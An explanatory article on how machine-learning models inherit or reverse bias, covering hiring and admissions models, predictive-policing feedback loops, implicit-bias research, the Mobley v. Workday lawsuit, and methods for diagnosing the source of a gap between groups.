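Research on bail suggests that a model trained on results can also help disadvantaged groups by predicting more accurately, even without bias reversal. Kleinberg and colleagues cite a study of pretrial release in New York in which an algorithm distinguished high-risk from low-risk defendants better than judges did. In principle, the city could have used it to jail 42% fewer people without an increase in crime. Black and Hispanic people, who made up nine-tenths of those in jail, would have gained the most.

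### Learning from human ratings

The evidence that models inherit prejudice from human ratings is more direct. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) used 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. The researchers treated these scores as correct, then added an artificial prejudice by raising men's scores and lowering women's. The average change ranged from 0 to 2.5 points in each direction, so the largest added gap was 5 points.

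They trained models on the altered scores without giving them a column for sex. The models used numerical representations of the applicants' résumés, essays, transcripts and recommendation letters. These representations revealed an applicant's sex almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.996. The researchers then ran a correspondence audit, in which the models scored a male and a female version of each application. They estimated that each point of prejudice added to the gap between men and women in the training scores changed the gap in the model's scores by about 0.9 points.

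Before the researchers added any prejudice, the model favoured the female versions by about 0.6 points, possibly because of omitted-variable bias. A moderate prejudice against women would have cancelled this out, so equal scores for the male and female versions would not have shown that the ratings were fair.

### Which model would a company choose?

A company that has a prejudiced manager's records could train a model to predict success among the people hired, or one to imitate the manager. The first model reverses the prejudice, and the second inherits it. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (Jin, 2022) compares the profit from each when a firm screens applicants from the disfavoured group. The two are equally profitable at exactly one level of prejudice. The firm earns more with the first model if the manager's prejudice is below that level, and more with the second if it is above.

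The original hiring example shows why. Suppose a good hire earns the firm 1 and a bad one costs it 1.5, so hiring pays if the chance of success is above 60%. The model trained on successful hires predicts an 80% chance of success for everyone in group B, so the firm hires all 100. Half of them succeed, and the firm loses 25 (50 earned minus 75 lost). The imitating model scores them at 25%, so with the same cut-off the firm hires nobody from B and loses nothing.

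Records from a very prejudiced manager can therefore give a later employer a financial reason to preserve the prejudice, even if nobody there shares it. But the choice between these two models is somewhat artificial, because a firm could also keep interviewing applicants from B, hire the best half of them and make money. Hiring a few at random would show that their average is 50%.

### Crime records that feed on themselves

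Predictive policing software uses records of past crimes to suggest where officers should patrol. It treats unrecorded crimes as if they had not happened, much as one of the hiring models counts rejected applicants as failures. If officers have patrolled one neighbourhood more heavily out of prejudice, the software should therefore inherit that prejudice.

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) tested this with drug crime in Oakland, California. The researchers estimated drug crime without police records by combining a national survey of drug use with an artificial population that matched the city's demographics. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests in 2010 were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

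The researchers then applied an algorithm published by PredPol, one of the largest American vendors, to the police records. As in models of earthquake aftershocks, each crime temporarily raises the predicted risk in the same place. The algorithm's only inputs are the type, place and time of past crimes. The researchers ran it for every day of 2011 and found that it would have targeted Black people for drug policing at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about equal.

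The first version of the simulation assumed that extra patrols would not find extra crime. In a second version, the researchers increased recorded crime by 20% wherever the algorithm sent officers and added the extra crimes to its data. The algorithm's predictions of crime became increasingly concentrated in the places it was already targeting.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain how this can happen even if officers are honest and equally observant everywhere. They represent the police records as an urn, with a red ball for every crime recorded in district A and a black ball for every one in district B. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching district and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

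Suppose the two districts have the same crime rate. The police should patrol them equally, but early luck has a lasting effect. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, A's long-run share of patrols is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. If the officer instead chose a district by tossing a coin every day, the police could eventually tell from the records that the crime rates were equal.

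If the rates differ, the result is more extreme. Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B. B gains balls slightly faster, so the police go there more often, and B then gains balls faster still. A gains none on days when nobody patrols it. Eventually almost all patrols go to B, although it has only a tenth more crime.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model on the Oakland data. The two districts with the most recorded incidents had an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day, so allocating patrols in proportion to crime would send 56.7% of officers to the first. The simulation eventually sent all of them there. Reports from residents reduce the problem because they do not depend on where officers go. When reports and police discoveries count equally, the researchers' formula gives the first district about 60% of patrols. This is much closer to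 56.7%, but the formula assumes that residents everywhere report crime at the true rate.

To stop the feedback, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes police discover in each district, in proportion to how often they go there. Suppose officers spend 90 days in A and 10 in B, and find one crime a day in each. Discarding 90% of A's crimes and 10% of B's leaves nine from each. In their simulations, this kept PredPol's predictions close to the correct shares, although the predictions still fluctuated.

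### Objections and evidence from real patrols

The Oakland study did not examine how any police force used the software. The Markup (2021) notes that it did not involve actual predictions, and that independent studies are few because vendors have not released their data. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, raises the more serious objection that most such software predicts crimes the public reports, such as burglary and robbery, and does not use drug arrests. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, but the distinction matters because a victim can report a burglary whether or not a patrol was nearby.

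The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a research organisation, replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that feedback can occur even if the estimates of drug use are wrong. If officers find more crime in targeted places, even data that starts out representative will become unrepresentative. This is true only if those discoveries are added to the software's data, so it does not fully answer the objection.

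Reports from the public have their own bias. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá with realistic differences in how often victims go to the police. Both models they tested predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims rarely report crimes. People there might get too little protection, a different harm from excessive patrols.

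Brantingham and colleagues also analysed a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between 2011 and 2013. Every day, officers received a map of 20 small areas to patrol. Either the algorithm or a human analyst was picked at random to choose the areas, and the officers did not know which. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's areas as in the analysts', but more crime took place there too.

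The trial is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests much more unequal than the analysts did. It does not show that either was fair, since the analysts may have been biased too. It also covered arrests but not stops or searches, and it was not designed to measure how feedback builds up over years.

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) later looked more closely at the targeted places in an unnamed American jurisdiction that used PredPol and had more than a million people. In November 2019, the police added two kinds of burglary to the crimes the software predicted. The software kept calculating the old target areas but no longer sent them to officers. Jabri could therefore compare similar areas with and without the additional patrols.

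The patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 target areas per shift, compared with an average of about 9. Crime did not appear to move to the surrounding streets. However, arrests became more unequal. In and around the target areas, arrests for serious violent crime fell among white people but not among Black people. There was weaker evidence that arrests of Black people in traffic incidents rose.

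These results suggest that feedback can either reduce or increase patrols in a targeted area. If patrols deter burglary, the area will record fewer burglaries, and the software will become less likely to send officers back. If patrols lead to more traffic stops and the software counts the offences that officers find, the area's recorded crime will rise and the software will send more patrols. The choice of crimes to predict therefore affects both which errors the software makes and whether they grow.

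The effect of predictive software also depends on what it replaces. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and compared predictive software with a simpler method that sends officers to places with a lot of past crime. Both methods produced feedback. The predictive software was fairer and more accurate over this period, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse in the long run. In some versions of the simulation, the extra patrols went to white neighbourhoods. Feedback amplifies whatever pattern is in the records, and that pattern need not be prejudice against a minority.

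According to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, Los Angeles stopped using the predictive policing software PredPol in 2020, Santa Cruz banned predictive policing later that year, and Oakland did the same in 2021. Courts still use scores that predict whether a person will be arrested again, and these may also inherit bias from arrest records. *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment* (2024) reviews many studies of racial differences in arrests, but finds that few researchers have tried to measure how much bias those records add to the scores.

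## How does this differ from a person's unconscious bias?

Implicit bias, or unconscious bias, is an association or preference that affects how a person judges a group without the person's intent or awareness. A recruiter may believe that race has nothing to do with a job and still judge a Black applicant's résumé less favorably. Neither this recruiter nor a biased model needs hostile intent to discriminate, which is why people often describe the model as if it were a biased person. The two differ in how consistently they discriminate, and methods that expose or correct bias in one often do not work on the other.

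### The Implicit Association Test

The best-known measure of implicit bias is the Implicit Association Test, which the psychologist Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues introduced in 1998. Caliskan and colleagues later adapted it for word embeddings. In the version about race, a person sorts faces and words as quickly as possible using two keys. In one round, white faces share a key with pleasant words and Black faces share a key with unpleasant words. In another round, Black faces share a key with the pleasant words. The test assumes that people sort faster when things they associate with each other share a key. The score is:

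*D = (average time when Black and pleasant share a key − average time when white and pleasant share a key) / standard deviation of all response times*

Suppose someone takes 800 milliseconds on average to respond in the round that pairs Black faces with pleasant words and 700 in the other. The standard deviation is 250. The score is 100 / 250 = 0.4, which researchers conventionally call a moderate preference for white people. A score of zero means the person was equally fast in both rounds.

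The score is a fairly noisy measure of an individual. When people take the test twice, their two scores correlate at only about 0.5. It is also doubtful that the associations are unconscious, since Adam Hahn and colleagues found in 2014 that people could predict their own results quite well. Someone may also be slower in one round because they know a stereotype, whether or not they believe it.

### Does the score predict behaviour?

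In 2009 Greenwald and colleagues combined 122 research reports and found an average correlation of 0.27 between scores on the Implicit Association Test and people's behaviour, judgements and physical reactions. For studies of Black and white Americans it was 0.24, compared with 0.12 for attitudes that people stated openly. Frederick Oswald and colleagues reanalysed the research on race and ethnicity in 2013, using different rules for which results to include. They found a correlation of about 0.15 and concluded that the test predicted behaviour no better than simple questions did. In 2019 Benedek Kurdi and colleagues analysed 217 reports covering about 36,000 people and found a small average correlation of about 0.1, with big differences between studies.

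Suppose half of a company's 100 recruiters discriminate. The company gives everyone the test and removes the 50 with the highest scores. If the correlation between scores and discrimination is 0.15, the company removes about 29 unfair recruiters and 21 fair ones, and keeps 21 unfair ones. If the correlation is 0.24, it removes about 19 fair recruiters and keeps about 19 unfair ones.

Greenwald and two colleagues replied to Oswald's team in 2015 that even a small correlation between associations and behaviour can mean large effects on society when millions of decisions are involved. This is true if the associations cause the behaviour, but a correlation cannot show that they do.

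In 2019, Patrick Forscher and colleagues looked for evidence that implicit associations affect behaviour by combining 492 studies, with 87,418 participants, that had tried to change those associations. Many methods changed the scores slightly, but these changes did not lead to changes in behaviour. Perhaps the associations have little influence on what people do, or perhaps most of the studies were too short and measured behaviour too crudely to detect an effect. The changes in scores also fade. In 2016, Calvin Lai and colleagues tested nine methods that all worked immediately, but none still had an effect after several hours to several days.

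### 83,000 applications to large employers

Correspondence audits measure discrimination directly, without assessing anyone's state of mind. Keita and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 such studies in 30 countries, which found that racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring was widespread and had changed little over time. Another review they cite found that employers discriminated against disabled, older and less attractive applicants at least as severely as against ethnic minorities.

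One of the most precise audits of hiring is by Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). They sent 83,643 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. Most jobs received eight applications, in pairs with one distinctively white and one distinctively Black name. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the white applicants and 23.0% of the Black ones. The gap was 2.1 percentage points after adjusting for other differences between the applications. At that rate, a Black applicant misses out on about one contact for every 48 applications.

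Earlier American audits typically found that white applicants received 36% more callbacks. In this audit they received 9% more, partly because these companies contacted a far larger share of applicants overall.

The average hides large differences between companies. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies that very probably discriminated against Black applicants. Men and women did equally well on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

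The audit does not show why this happened. The effect on the contact rate could be the same whether a recruiter dislikes Black people, uses race to guess at productivity, worries about customers' reactions or has an implicit bias. Kline and colleagues call what they measured disparate treatment "however motivated", and mention implicit bias only as a possibility.

The gap between white and Black applicants was larger in industries whose jobs involve a lot of contact with people, which is consistent with employers being concerned about how customers will react. Companies that contacted applicants from a central phone number had much smaller gaps, so the way a company organises hiring may matter. The gap varied little with which outside firm supplied a company's hiring website, which suggests that screening software does not explain the differences between employers. Nearly all of the gap was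 in voicemails, which 17.8% of white and 15.9% of Black applicants received, while both groups received emails and texts at almost the same rate. This may mean that people rather than automatic systems were responsible, although companies that phone applicants could also differ in other ways from those that write.

### A recruiter and a model compared

| | Recruiter with an implicit bias | Biased model |
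|---|---|---|
| **Where the bias is** | In memories and associations that nobody can read directly | In the formula, and in the data and label used to train it |
| **Whether it needs an attitude** | Usually thought to involve an association or preference | No |
| **Variation between cases** | High, since mood, time pressure and the previous applicant can matter | Low, since most models give identical files the same score |
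| **People affected by one fault** | Applicants whom this recruiter assesses | Everyone whom the model scores, possibly at many employers |
| **Rerunning a case** | Hardly possible, because the recruiter remembers the résumé | Easy for anyone with access |
| **How to change it** | Hide names, set criteria in advance or use structured interviews | Change the data, features, label or cut-off |

The second row shows the clearest difference. The hospital algorithm that predicted cost ranked Black patients too low because its builders had chosen a poor label. This could happen without the model or its builders having any negative association with Black people. A language model is closer to having an implicit bias, because it learns associations between groups and qualities from text.

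The differences in the third and fourth rows affect how the harm is distributed. Suppose that 10% of recruiters reject everyone from group B, and that every qualified member of B applies to ten randomly chosen employers. On average, each applicant loses one application to prejudice, and almost all of them reach at least one unprejudiced recruiter. Now suppose that all ten employers use the same model, which wrongly rejects 10% of these applicants. The average loss is still one application, but one person in ten loses all ten applications and the others lose none.

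A human recruiter is also much harder to test than a model. To have a good chance of detecting a gap of two percentage points, a researcher would need about 7,000 applications from each group, far more than one recruiter could assess under constant conditions. Kline and colleagues could therefore draw conclusions about companies, but could say little about individual jobs except that at least 7% of them discriminated against Black names. If a model always gives the same answer to the same file, a single pair of applications differing only in the name shows exactly how much the name changed that applicant's score. A language model's answers can vary, so researchers have to repeat each test, but they can do so thousands of times without earlier tests affecting later ones.

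Each of the three sources of bias in training data has a counterpart in people.

Selection bias affects a recruiter who has met few members of a group. If she has worked with two graduates of a certain college and one of them failed, she may conclude that half of its graduates are unsuitable. Like a bank with records of only 25 farmers, she has too few cases and sees results only for people who were selected. She may also remember one dramatic failure better than ten uneventful successes and give it more weight, whereas each row of a model's training data normally counts equally unless the model's builders decide otherwise.

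Hidden variables affect people's decisions too. Phelps and Arrow developed the theory of statistical discrimination to explain how human employers behave. But a recruiter can ask about a missing fact. If a résumé has a two-year gap, she may learn in an interview that the applicant was caring for a parent, while a model's output depends only on the columns in its data. The interview also gives her information that could bias her decision, such as the applicant's accent, weight or clothes.

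People absorb inherited social bias from films, conversation and the workplaces they know. A recruiter who has met mostly male engineers remembers them accurately, just as a data set can accurately record an unequal society. Unlike a model, she may also want to hire people like herself, or notice that her first impression was unfair and change her mind.

### Bias without a biased rule

In *Algorithmic Bias: On the Implicit Biases of Social Technology*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues that human and algorithmic bias can share a structure. She describes a program that predicts whether people are good with computers. It finds the people in its training data who are closest in age to the new person and predicts that the new person is like most of them. Suppose it compares a 75-year-old with the five people closest in age, and four of them are bad with computers. The program predicts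 that the 75-year-old is too, although its code contains no rule about older people. The prediction comes from a pattern in the data and a harmless instruction to copy the most similar cases.

Johnson argues that a person's bias can work the same way. A shop assistant might decide how much help to offer a customer by recalling similar customers, without holding any general belief about old people. If asked whether he thinks they are bad with computers, he could honestly say no.

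Johnson gives three explanations for the pattern in the program's data. The builder might have introduced selection bias by collecting the data at a library on a day when teenagers were teaching residents of an assisted-living home to use social media. Whoever labelled the data might have been prejudiced. Or older people might really be worse with computers on average, perhaps because society has treated them unequally. She thinks this last kind of pattern arguably causes many real cases of algorithmic bias. All three explanations could apply equally to the shop assistant's memories.

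If no rule contains the bias, deleting a rule won't remove it. Johnson calls a related difficulty the "Proxy Problem". People rely on proxies as models do, so a voter who resolves to ignore a candidate's sex may still react to feminine clothes. Discouraging proxies can also make the judgements of both people and programs less accurate. Johnson concludes that there is no purely algorithmic solution, and that reformers have to weaken the social patterns that make proxies informative.

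She argues convincingly that bias doesn't require a stored stereotype, but her example is unusually favourable because a program that compares new people with old cases contains no general rule. If the same builder used logistic regression, the model would contain a negative weight for age, and anyone who opened the file could read it. The example also doesn't show how often human bias works by comparison with remembered cases. Even if a person and a program share a structure, the person may still be more to blame, because he can think about how he treats others and decide to do better.

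The psychologists Keith Payne, Heidi Vuletich and Kristjen Lundberg argued in 2017 that implicit bias reflects a person's surroundings more than the person, an idea they called "the bias of crowds". Individual scores on the Implicit Association Test change a lot from one occasion to the next, but averages for cities, counties and countries are stable. The three argue that the test mostly measures which associations a person's surroundings have brought to mind at that moment. In a later study, Payne and colleagues found that white residents of American counties that had depended more on slavery in 1860 had a stronger average preference for white people.

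Paul Connor and Ellen Evers objected in 2020 that the same data fit a simpler explanation. If everyone has a stable bias and the test measures it badly, individual scores will fluctuate while averages stay stable, because averaging cancels out random errors. The average of 100 people has a tenth as much random error as one person's score. Stable averages are therefore weak evidence for the theory, although the link with slavery suggests that local history matters.

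If Payne and colleagues are right, a short training course for recruiters has the same weakness as retraining a model on the same data. The course may briefly change the recruiters' associations, but the recruiters then return to the workplace and the media that produced them. This would fit Lai's finding that the effects disappeared within days.

### People who take advice from a biased model

A person and a model often decide together, and employers commonly present the person as a safeguard. The doctors who could override the health-cost algorithm corrected little of its bias. Experiments can compare the same kind of decision made with and without a model's advice.

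In 2022, Hammaad Adam and colleagues tested how a biased model's advice affects people's decisions. They asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to read summaries of calls about men in a mental health crisis and choose whether to send medical help or the police. Without advice, participants' decisions did not differ by the men's race or religion. When a biased model recommended the police more often for African American and Muslim men, both groups chose the police more often for these men. But when the same model only flagged a risk of violence, without recommending what to do, their decisions remained unbiased.

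Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on hiring, in which 528 people chose between applicants of different races. They chose applicants from every group at equal rates when they had no advice or advice from a neutral model. When the model's advice favoured one group, they followed it up to 90% of the time. Participants who took an Implicit Association Test before screening the résumés were 13% more likely to select candidates who did not fit common stereotypes about race and status. This result is more hopeful than Forscher's, but it shows the immediate effect of a reminder, not a lasting change.

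A biased system may continue to influence people after they stop using it. Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute (2023) asked people to classify tissue samples for an invented disease with help from a system that made a systematic error. They kept making the same error when they later worked alone. The error did not concern a social group, but a recruiter could acquire a new prejudice in the same way.

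The tasks were simulated, and participants may have relied on the advice more than they would have if a mistake could have hurt a real patient or gotten them fired. Trusting a model is also reasonable if it is usually right. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that a fair person will correct an unfair model's bias. The flags in Adam's experiment suggest that the form of the advice matters, because people who received only a description still had to make the decision themselves.

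### What the law makes of unintended bias

In American employment law, disparate treatment requires an intention to discriminate, so it is hard to apply to people who are unaware of their bias. But Kline and colleagues note that a victim does not need explicit evidence of intent, because a court may infer a motive from differences in treatment. A woman who shows that a manager promoted less qualified men can have a case even if the manager sincerely denies prejudice. The same inference is harder to draw about a model that never receives anyone's race or sex and applies one formula to everybody. Disparate impact doesn't require intent, so it is the more natural basis for a claim about software.

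Mobley v. Workday, a lawsuit that began in 2023, is testing how these rules apply. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised the allegations in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024). Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. He alleges that the tools reflect employers' biases and were trained on biased data.

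Workday argued that it only supplies software and is not covered by laws about employers. Judge Rita Lin rejected this argument at the first stage of the case, in the same July 2024 ruling in *Mobley v. Workday*. She reasoned that Workday can be liable as employers' agent if they delegate rejecting applicants to it, and that the statutes do not distinguish "an automated agent" from "a live human one". A spreadsheet company would not be liable if an employer used its software to filter out older applicants, because the spreadsheet does not take part in choosing whom to hire.

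The judge allowed the claims of disparate impact to proceed but dismissed those of intentional discrimination. She accepted that the tools could plausibly detect Mobley's race and age from his résumé, which listed a degree from a historically Black college and his graduation year, 1995. Mobley also argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but under the precedents that bind the court, knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it. Proof that a bank knew its model underrated punctual tenants would therefore not be enough to show intentional discrimination.

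In the next major ruling, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the court allowed Mobley to notify other people who might want to join his age claim. The group consists of people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 2020 and did not receive a recommendation. Workday suggested that the group could include hundreds of millions of people, but the judge held that its size was no reason to deny them notice. Because the alleged discrimination came from one recommendation system, she treated the system as a single policy that either had a disparate impact or did not.

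The Supreme Court reached the opposite result in 2011 in a case about human decisions. It refused to let about 1.5 million female Walmart employees sue as a group, largely because many different managers had decided their pay and promotions. When one model makes the decisions, the people it discriminates against have that model in common. The Workday ruling is preliminary, though, and Workday can ask the court to break up the group after the parties have exchanged evidence. The company denies that it recommends or screens out applicants, and says that its customers can turn the AI features off.

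In January 2026, Workday argued in *Mobley v. Workday* that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have taken that view. The judge rejected the argument in March (HRExaminer, *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*), and in July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling before the case ends (Mealey's, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026).

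One of the newer claims against Workday concerns proxies for disability. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) describes an allegation that hiring tools can infer illness from medical leave or from patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. In June 2026 the judge allowed this claim to continue, along with claims under Californian law. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

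### The government's retreat from disparate impact

While the lawsuit continued, the federal government began to abandon disparate impact, the legal doctrine the suit relies on. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, had supported Mobley in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the guidance on algorithms the agency had cited was later deleted. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law.

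The EEOC also plans to withdraw the main parts of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the source of the four-fifths rule. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the guidelines have been the agency's framework since 1978 for measuring the adverse impact of hiring tests and deciding whether a test is valid. Ogletree Deakins, another law firm, reports that the government's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027.

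The law firm Husch Blackwell describes the Justice Department's legal opinion on the guidelines and a response by former agency leaders. The department sees a conflict between the two doctrines. An employer afraid of being sued over a gap between groups may try to close it by treating applicants differently because of their race, which is disparate treatment. The department would presume that hiring procedures are related to the job and object only to those with no plausible connection to it. The former officials answer that the Supreme Court has repeatedly found that the two doctrines can coexist, and that the department relies on an opinion that only one justice signed.

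The conflict does not arise with every remedy. Replacing a bad label or adding a missing fact can reduce a gap without using anyone's race, and the threat of a disparate-impact claim gives companies a reason to look for such changes.

The government's decision does not end private lawsuits like Mobley's. Congress wrote disparate impact into the main federal law on employment discrimination in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. But applicants now have less help from agencies that can investigate employers. That help matters more when a model makes the decision than when a person does, because an applicant cannot easily tell that software rejected her, let alone how it scored everyone else.

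### Are models easier to inspect than people?

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that bias is, or at least could be, easier to investigate in a model than in a person. A recruiter accused of discrimination may lie about why she made a decision, or she may not know. Psychologists have found that people often make choices automatically and construct the reasons afterwards. With a model, an investigator can find out which data and label the builders used, change one fact about an applicant and observe the new score. Anyone with access to a complicated model can run it to see what it does, even if they can't tell from reading its code.

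"Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms" distinguishes two algorithms that people tend to confuse. The "screener" scores applicants, while the "trainer" uses past data to produce the screener. Human bias usually enters through choices about the trainer, such as which result to predict (the label) and which past cases to use. If someone keeps a record of these choices, and of any decisions where a recruiter overrides the model, an investigator can work out whether a gap between men and women comes from the label, the features, the training data or differences that existed before anyone applied.

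Kleinberg and colleagues say this depends on the law requiring companies to store the model and its training data and make them available for examination. Without such rules, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

The usual reply is that this condition is rarely met, and that researchers had exceptional access to the health-cost algorithm. Johnson notes that companies often keep commercial models secret to protect their business or their clients' security.

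Even a lawsuit may not provide access. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes a May 2026 ruling in the Workday case. Workday has said publicly that it tests its tools for bias, and the plaintiffs asked for the data from those tests. The court refused because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, which made them confidential. The plaintiffs also asked Workday for its customers' data on applicants. The court found that Workday had no legal right to obtain those data on demand, although some of the customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday.

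The rule that protected Workday's tests may encourage other companies to test their models, since they don't have to fear handing the results to an opponent. But it also lets a company advertise that it tests for bias while keeping the findings to itself. Maatman and colleagues, lawyers at a firm that advises employers, recommend that companies have their lawyers direct such tests to keep them confidential.

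The plaintiffs won access to the reports Workday gives the government on the demographics of its own workforce, which uses the same tools. According to Seyfarth, the EEOC has since voted 2–1 to propose ending such reports for all employers, but the proposal is not yet final.

People without access to a model can still audit it the way Kline and colleagues audited human recruiters, by sending matched applications and counting the replies. This can show that an employer discriminates, but not whether the cause is a recruiter, a model or a recruiter following a model's advice.

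## How can one tell which source is at work, and what repairs it?

A gap between groups does not show what caused it, because different faults can produce identical records. Suppose four banks each have records of 1,000 loans to group A, of which 700 were repaid, and 1,000 loans to group B, of which 600 were repaid.

| What happened at the bank | Source of the gap | How often B really repays |
|---|---|---|
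| Staff digitised 500 of B's files from a mining town, where a quarter of B live and 40% repay, and 500 from the city, where the rest live and 80% repay | Selection bias | 70% |
| People with steady jobs repay 80% of the time and others 40%, but nobody recorded job security. Three-quarters of A and half of B have steady jobs | Hidden variable | 60% on average |
| Staff ignored short delays by borrowers from A, but entered 100 borrowers from B who paid a few days late as defaulters | Inherited social bias, in a false label | 70% |
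| Employers pay B less for the same work, which makes loans harder to repay | Inherited social bias, in accurate records | 60% |

Even a cleverer algorithm cannot use these figures to tell the banks apart. An analyst may suspect that staff entered some of B's repaid loans as defaults, but the recorded repayment rate of 60% fits a true rate of 60% with no false entries, 75% with a fifth of the repayments entered wrongly, or 80% with a quarter. Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025) point out in *ProbLog4Fairness* that the same problem arises when a program learns the true labels and the rate of false entries together. To choose between answers that fit the data equally well, the analyst needs further evidence, such as more cases, another column or a second measure of the result.

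### Plotting error against the amount of data

To find out whether a group has too few cases, an analyst can train the same kind of model on larger and larger portions of the data and plot each group's error. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, proposed this test. They divide a group's expected error into three parts:

*error = noise + bias + variance*

Variance is error due to chance in which cases were sampled, since another sample of the same size would have produced a different model. It shrinks as the sample grows. "Bias" here has a narrow technical meaning: the error of a model too simple to fit the group, as when the college uses a single cut-off for two groups with different patterns. Noise is the error that even the best possible prediction from the recorded features would make, and hidden variables add to it. The gap in error between two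 groups is the sum of their differences in variance, bias and noise.

As the number of cases from a group, *n*, increases, its error usually falls along a curve of this form:

*error = floor + a / nᵇ*

The floor is the noise plus any bias that remains with unlimited data. In the table, *a* is 100 percentage points and *b* is ½, so the error is 10 points above the floor with 100 cases and 1 point above it with 10,000.

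| Cases from group B | 25 | 100 | 400 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error if the floor is 15% | 35% | 25% | 20% | 17% | 16% |
| Error if the floor is 24% | 44% | 34% | 29% | 26% | 25% |

Suppose two lenders each have an error rate of 16% for group A and 25% for group B, a gap of 9 points. The first has 100 cases from B and an error floor of 15% for that group, while the second has 10,000 cases and a floor of 24%. Adding 2,400 cases from B would reduce the first lender's gap to one point, but doubling the second lender's cases would reduce its gap by less than half a point.

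Chen and colleagues tried the test on American census records of 32,561 people, using a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 training cases reduced the gap between men's and women's false negative rates by 40% (a false negative is a high earner whom the model classed as a low earner). The fitted curves suggest that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 4 percentage points in false negatives and 8 in false positives. The false positive gap was already about 8 points in a model trained on most of the data (11.1% for men and 3.3% for women), so more data of the same kind would hardly change it.

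Counting the records from each group cannot replace the test. In the notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, the researchers' model predicted deaths most accurately for Hispanic patients, even though they made up only 3.4% of the total.

The analyst needs the training data, each person's group and the means to retrain the model many times, which rules out most outsiders. Even then, the curve can mislead, because it shows only the effect of adding more data from the same source. The bank that digitised the mining town's files would see B's recorded rate settle at 60% and might conclude that its sample was fine. Comparing the files with a full list of customers by place would expose the problem. The curve also measures error against the recorded label, which may itself be biased, a problem Chen and colleagues left outside the scope of their work.

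A high floor can also have more than one explanation: the model may be too simple, or the data may lack a relevant fact. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) defines noise and bias relative to the best possible model, which researchers usually do not have, so they often cannot estimate either directly. But noise is the same for every model that uses the same features. If a more flexible model lowers group B's floor, the original model was too simple. If several quite different models reach the same floor, a missing fact is the more likely explanation.

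### Adding a suspected missing fact

An analyst who suspects a hidden variable can collect it for a sample of people and retrain the model. At the bank that did not record job security, a model without group information would predict 65% for everyone. Group A would repay 5 points more often than predicted and group B 5 points less often. When the model is retrained with job security, both errors disappear, and steady workers in both groups get a score of 80%. The average scores still differ, at 70% for A and 60% for B, so the analyst has to check the errors and not just the averages.

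Chen and colleagues suggest looking for the missing fact where the gap in error rates between groups is widest. In the census data, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women in executive and managerial jobs, compared with 15.7% of high-earning men. In other occupations, the figures were 54.3% and 46.1%. "Manager" may cover jobs with very different pay, so finer categories might help. Among the hospital's cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, so their records would be a sensible place to look for missing medical facts.

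If the new column makes no difference, the analyst has ruled out only that column. When Blattner and Nelson added payday loans to credit records, the gap in accuracy remained, but some other unrecorded fact could still explain it. If the gap does close, that isn't conclusive either, because the new column may be a proxy for the group.

People can make a related mistake when they test decisions for discrimination by comparing applicants with similar records. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants from A and 40 of 100 from B have a school diploma, and an employer hires everyone who has one and nobody else, although a diploma has nothing to do with how well people do the job. The hiring rates differ by 40 percentage points, but the gap disappears if an analyst compares only people with the same education. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court found that a diploma requirement of this kind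 had an unlawful disparate impact, which controlling for the diploma would have hidden.

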